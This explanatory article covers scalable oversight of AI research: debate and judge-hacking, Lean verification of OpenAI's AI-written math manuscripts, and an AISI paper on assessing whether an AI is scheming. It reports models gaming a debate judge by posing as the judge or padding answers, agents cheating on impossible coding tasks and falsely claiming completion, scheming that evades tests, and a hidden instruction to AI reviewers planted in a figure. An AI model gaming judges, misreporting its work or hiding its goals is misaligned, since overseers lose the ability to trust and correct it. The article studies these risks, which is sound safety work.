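Researchers use mathematics and code because an answer key shows them when the judge is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to use debate for tasks such as open-ended research, and for aspects of code that tests don't cover, such as how easy it will be to maintain. Some results should carry over to these tasks better than others.

The hacking probably carries over to other subjects, because pretending to be the judge, writing at length and using capital letters have nothing to do with mathematics. Kenton and colleagues tried training on only a fifth of the problems. On unseen problems, a model rewarded using the true answers did much worse, while a model rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses from one problem to the next, whereas the mathematical skills needed differ. A model that learns a trick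 on a few fuzzy questions might then quickly start using it on the rest.

It is less clear that the protection carries over to social science. In the successful pairings, the judge was able to check what the critic said because the critic named a failing input or a square in a grid. When a critic says that a study's sample is unrepresentative, the judge has no similar way to check the claim. Bob's quibbles about wording seldom won him a majority of the votes in mathematics, where most problems have a clear meaning. In a social science project, almost every choice is open to that kind of objection, and some of the objections are valid. A judge would have to tell which objections matter, and a model that merely summarises criticism can't do that.

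Fuzzy tasks may be easier in one respect, because a judge who assesses the quality of a piece of work can count a bad step against it directly. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct. The answer may still be right even if Bob shows that a step is wrong, so the judge has to work out the answer for itself.

Developers would also lose the warning signals that depend on an answer key. At Google DeepMind, the unopposed model's falling accuracy exposed the hacking, and the answer key confirmed that the word limit had worked. Without a key, developers could still notice that Bob wins every debate, or find the fake verdicts by reading transcripts. A subtler trick would look like progress, because the reward would rise. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and treating a much stronger model's judgement as the correct answer.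 That would show whether a small judge drifts from the strong one, but not whether the strong one judges research well.

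## Judging a whole body of research

A confident tone or a long critique can sway a language model that judges mathematics, but not proof-checking software such as Lean. Someone first has to write the statement and proof in Lean's formal language. Lean then checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and whether each lemma establishes exactly what later steps need.

In a formal proof, therefore, many checked pieces do add up to a sound conclusion. A few random checks would probably miss one false step among 1,024, but Lean checks them all. Lean also stops obfuscated arguments. Alice might persuade a judge that RSA-2048 is prime, but Lean would accept her argument only with a proof of its one false step, which does not exist.

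A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account go overdrawn. Someone defines the balance as deposits minus withdrawals, using Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for these numbers, so it will accept a proof that the balance never falls below zero, however much the customer withdraws. The proof is valid but useless to the bank. Reading a statement usually takes much less work than reading its proof, but an advanced result can depend on dozens of definitions, any of which might contain a mistake like this.

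### What Lean covered in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

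In August, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and formalised the argument for each in Lean. Lean proofs covered only about 42% of the main results in the October manuscripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 of these results had no Lean proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results might be wrong.

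OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI. Lean would have rejected an argument with the wrong sign.

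Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Knowing how many there were would help readers judge the results. If the model wrongly marked as solved 1% of the problems it could not solve, the 372 results would include about 37 false ones, or one in ten, before any checking.

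People may take a long time to check the results that Lean doesn't cover. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study advised OpenAI on the release but stressed that the group's involvement did not validate the results.

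Even when a paper comes with a Lean proof, that proof may not verify the paper's argument. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

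Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch, provided the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's method can't rely on Lean's check, because Lean didn't check that method. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

### Deciding whether an AI is safe

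Nobody knows how to write "this AI will not deceive its developers" as a formal statement, let alone prove it. Developers have to judge whether it is true from many experiments, none of which settles the question alone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what could go wrong as AI agents do more of this research. All four researchers work at AISI, and three had worked on the debate safety case.

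Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people and copies of one AI system study whether its successor is safe. If it is, the successor joins the research on the next system, and so on. Each round produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming either, but argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong without anyone sabotaging it.

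The reason is that the research combines crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, though few could define exactly what makes it a picture of one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a different AI.

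Safety research can't avoid that kind of decision. A developer can't put an AI in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models trained to misbehave, and then judge how relevant the results are. Tasks that look crisp can also contain fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

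Human scientists get such judgements wrong too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The mistake was tolerable because later work corrected it. With a powerful AI, people might not discover that the safety assessment was wrong until after they had deployed the system.

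That argument is strongest for systems that could do irreparable harm. Developers can still learn from mistakes with weaker ones, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. They worry that methods that work on these models may fail on stronger ones, and that developers would have no safe way to find out.

### Why the errors may be harder to spot

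If developers train research agents on human approval, they remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones, so they find 50 and miss 50. Training then removes every kind of error they caught. The next batch of work contains 5 easy errors and 45 hard ones, and reviewers find only 9. The work seems more than five times better, but the number of errors they miss has fallen only from 50 to 41. This assumes that training creates no new errors. Bowkis and colleagues think the training could also make errors harder to spot over time.

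Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make and that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who knows about this problem can fix it in seconds. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the same information might leak in ways a reviewer would never check.

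Another difficulty is that agents can produce research much faster than people can read it, and reviewers in a hurry miss more. They already miss errors that are easy to check, even ones as clear-cut as citing a paper that doesn't exist. Retraction Watch reports on an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which about one in 277 of those published in early 2026 had this error, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* also describes a published biomechanics paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph.

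Current agents make many blatant errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures are evidence that agents will misreport their work, but not that people will fail to notice, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

Future safety research may also rely on arguments that people can't follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb that an AI learned from huge amounts of data. Reviewers of this research would be in the same position as the supervisors of the particle accelerator.

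### Five studies that share an assumption

Even if reviewers catch every error in every study, they may still draw the wrong conclusion from all the studies together. OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts are a simple example of results that fail together, since one wrong sign invalidated three papers. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he wasn't surprised that an error had cascaded.

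Consider five studies that each look for signs of scheming in a new AI. If the AI is scheming, each study has a 10% chance of missing it. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

$$0.1^5=0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. But suppose all five assume that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. If that assumption is the only thing that can go wrong, they all fail together, and the chance is one in ten.

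Most real cases lie between these extremes. In the table, each study still has a 10% chance of missing the scheming. If the shared assumption is false, all five miss it, and otherwise they fail independently.

| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Chance that all five studies miss the scheming |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 100 |
| 5% | about 1 in 20 |
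| 10% | 1 in 10 |

A 1% doubt about the assumption makes a joint failure about a thousand times more likely. More studies of the same kind hardly help, since twenty of them would still all fail together about once in 100 cases.

The difference could easily change the decision. Suppose the studies never raise a false alarm, and a developer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming. If all five studies find nothing, that probability falls to about one in 400,000 if the developer treats them as independent, but only to about one in 41, the same as after a single study, if either all of them fail or none do.

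Checking the studies one at a time won't reveal this. Five reviewers could each examine one study and correctly conclude that it has a 10% chance of missing a scheming AI, but a developer who multiplied those probabilities could still be wrong by a factor of 10,000. The reviewers would have to compare the studies with one another.

Comparing studies in pairs may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies can depend on each other as a group even when every pair looks independent. For example, suppose two coin tosses determine which of three studies mislead. The first study misleads if the first coin lands heads, the second if the second coin lands heads, and the third if the two coins match. Each study misleads half the time, and knowing that one misled gives no information about whether any other single study did. But all three mislead whenever both coins land heads, which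 happens one time in four, instead of the one in eight expected if all three were independent.

Studies in an automated research programme could share many sources of error. Copies of the same agent have the same training and may have picked up the same mistakes from one reward model. The human reviewers may have the same biases, and the papers may rely on the same methods. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all accept one theory of how AI models behave. Errors may also become correlated suddenly. If a new AI learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

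Debate can help when a debater knows what the studies have in common. Bob could say that all five assume the AI behaves the same way in tests, and a judge could confirm that by reading a few paragraphs. But Bob can't point out a connection that nobody has noticed. Even when everyone knows about the assumption, somebody has to make a fuzzy judgement about whether the chance that it is false is nearer 0.1% or 5%.

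Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine correlated probabilities. Stable decompositions allow for errors that coincide in the most harmful way, but in this example that means assuming a joint failure rate of one in ten. This assumption is cautious, but it gives the developer no credit for any study after the first, even if the studies are independent.

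A developer could instead rely on a few key studies, which would be easier to compare. But if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that summarise the whole collection's findings. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Its success would measure how much information the summary had kept, but not whether those conclusions were true, so an assumption shared by the whole collection could survive in the summary.

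### Trusting AI research less

Some readers thought the paper exaggerated the danger of false confidence. One argued that people give less weight to work from sources they don't fully trust. They will know that some AI-generated research is bad, but not which papers, so they might give millions of AI papers only as much weight as thousands of human ones. On this view, automation would be less useful than people hope, but it wouldn't usually make them overconfident.

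That is a reasonable prediction about how people treat one doubtful paper, but it is less reassuring for a large collection. Suppose a cautious developer assumes that each study has a 50% chance of missing a scheming AI. After twenty favourable studies, multiplying the probabilities as if the studies were independent gives about a one-in-a-million chance that all of them missed it. The developer has to limit how much the whole collection can count, and setting that limit requires estimating how much the studies have in common.

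Another reader compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how likely the loans were to default together. Each model was reasonable on those data, but the combined position was disastrous when prices fell. The reader doubted that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody had a reason to question where it came from. This objection goes further than the paper, since it implies that even a good estimate of the known correlations can be worthless.

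An engineer who tests physical AI systems was more optimistic. Testers in that field list the situations that matter, then measure how many their tests have covered and whether the system behaved properly in each. This turns part of a vague judgement about safety into something they can count. The engineer conceded that the method doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence, and that the hardest cases are systems that behave differently because someone is testing them.

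Another reader hoped that AI would develop a whole theory of alignment from first principles, instead of running safety tests on the next model. Such a theory might make much more of the work crisp, and Lean could check its proofs. Someone would still have to judge whether its assumptions describe the actual AI, and if they judged wrongly, a valid theorem could be as useless as the one about overdrafts.

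### Learning fuzzy judgement from easier tasks

A developer might avoid supervising the hardest judgements by training agents on easier tasks and hoping that the skill carries over, or *generalises*. Some people in the field expect that training on an ever wider range of tasks with checkable answers will eventually produce good judgement on fuzzy ones too. They can point out that models already write well, although no program can verify good writing.

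Bowkis and colleagues don't think writing is a good example. People can usually tell whether a text is well written, so developers can train models on their feedback directly. Success with writing may therefore show only that human feedback works where human judgement is reliable.

They consider a more promising version, training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The answers are known, so the training signal is sound. To predict well, the agent may have to learn what makes models honest or dishonest, and it might then be able to design a better test. But it might equally learn the quirks of the existing tests. If those tests can't distinguish an honest model from one that behaves honestly only during tests, an agent could predict every result without learning the difference.

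The developer can't directly check whether the skill has carried over, because that would require judging the agent's work on the hard task. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when skills will carry over. The other is better oversight of the hard task, which returns to debate and amplification. Oversight might be easier here, though, because people could use it to check a sample of the agent's work instead of rewarding every attempt.

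Researchers can at least run tests where they know the answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, or tasks that experts can judge and laypeople can't. A developer could train an agent on easy tasks, then see how often its fuzzy judgements on these problems match the known answers. Good results would be evidence for generalisation, but only on questions that people have answered.

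### Research scored by its results

Another way to avoid judging a research agent's arguments is to reward it for a measured result. Burns and colleagues introduced a suitable measure in 2023, in their work on *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They trained strong models on the imperfect answers of weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score, called *performance gap recovered*, is

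$$\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak answers}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers}-\text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 90% when trained on correct answers and 81% when trained on the weak model's answers, then the score is $(81-60)/(90-60)=70\%$.

Anthropic has set AI agents to improving this score. An agent can't raise it by writing a persuasive paper, and a method that scores well has worked on the test questions, whether or not anyone understands why. The score corrects the agents much as winning and losing games corrected AlphaGo Zero.

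But the score can be calculated only for questions with known answers, because the formula includes a model trained on correct answers. Someone still has to judge whether the method would work on questions nobody can answer. The weak model's mistakes may also be more scattered than people's, and so easier for a strong model to ignore.

People chose this score and can argue about its faults. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually propose their own measures and optimise them. A hidden flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that used it, and those studies would appear to confirm one another.
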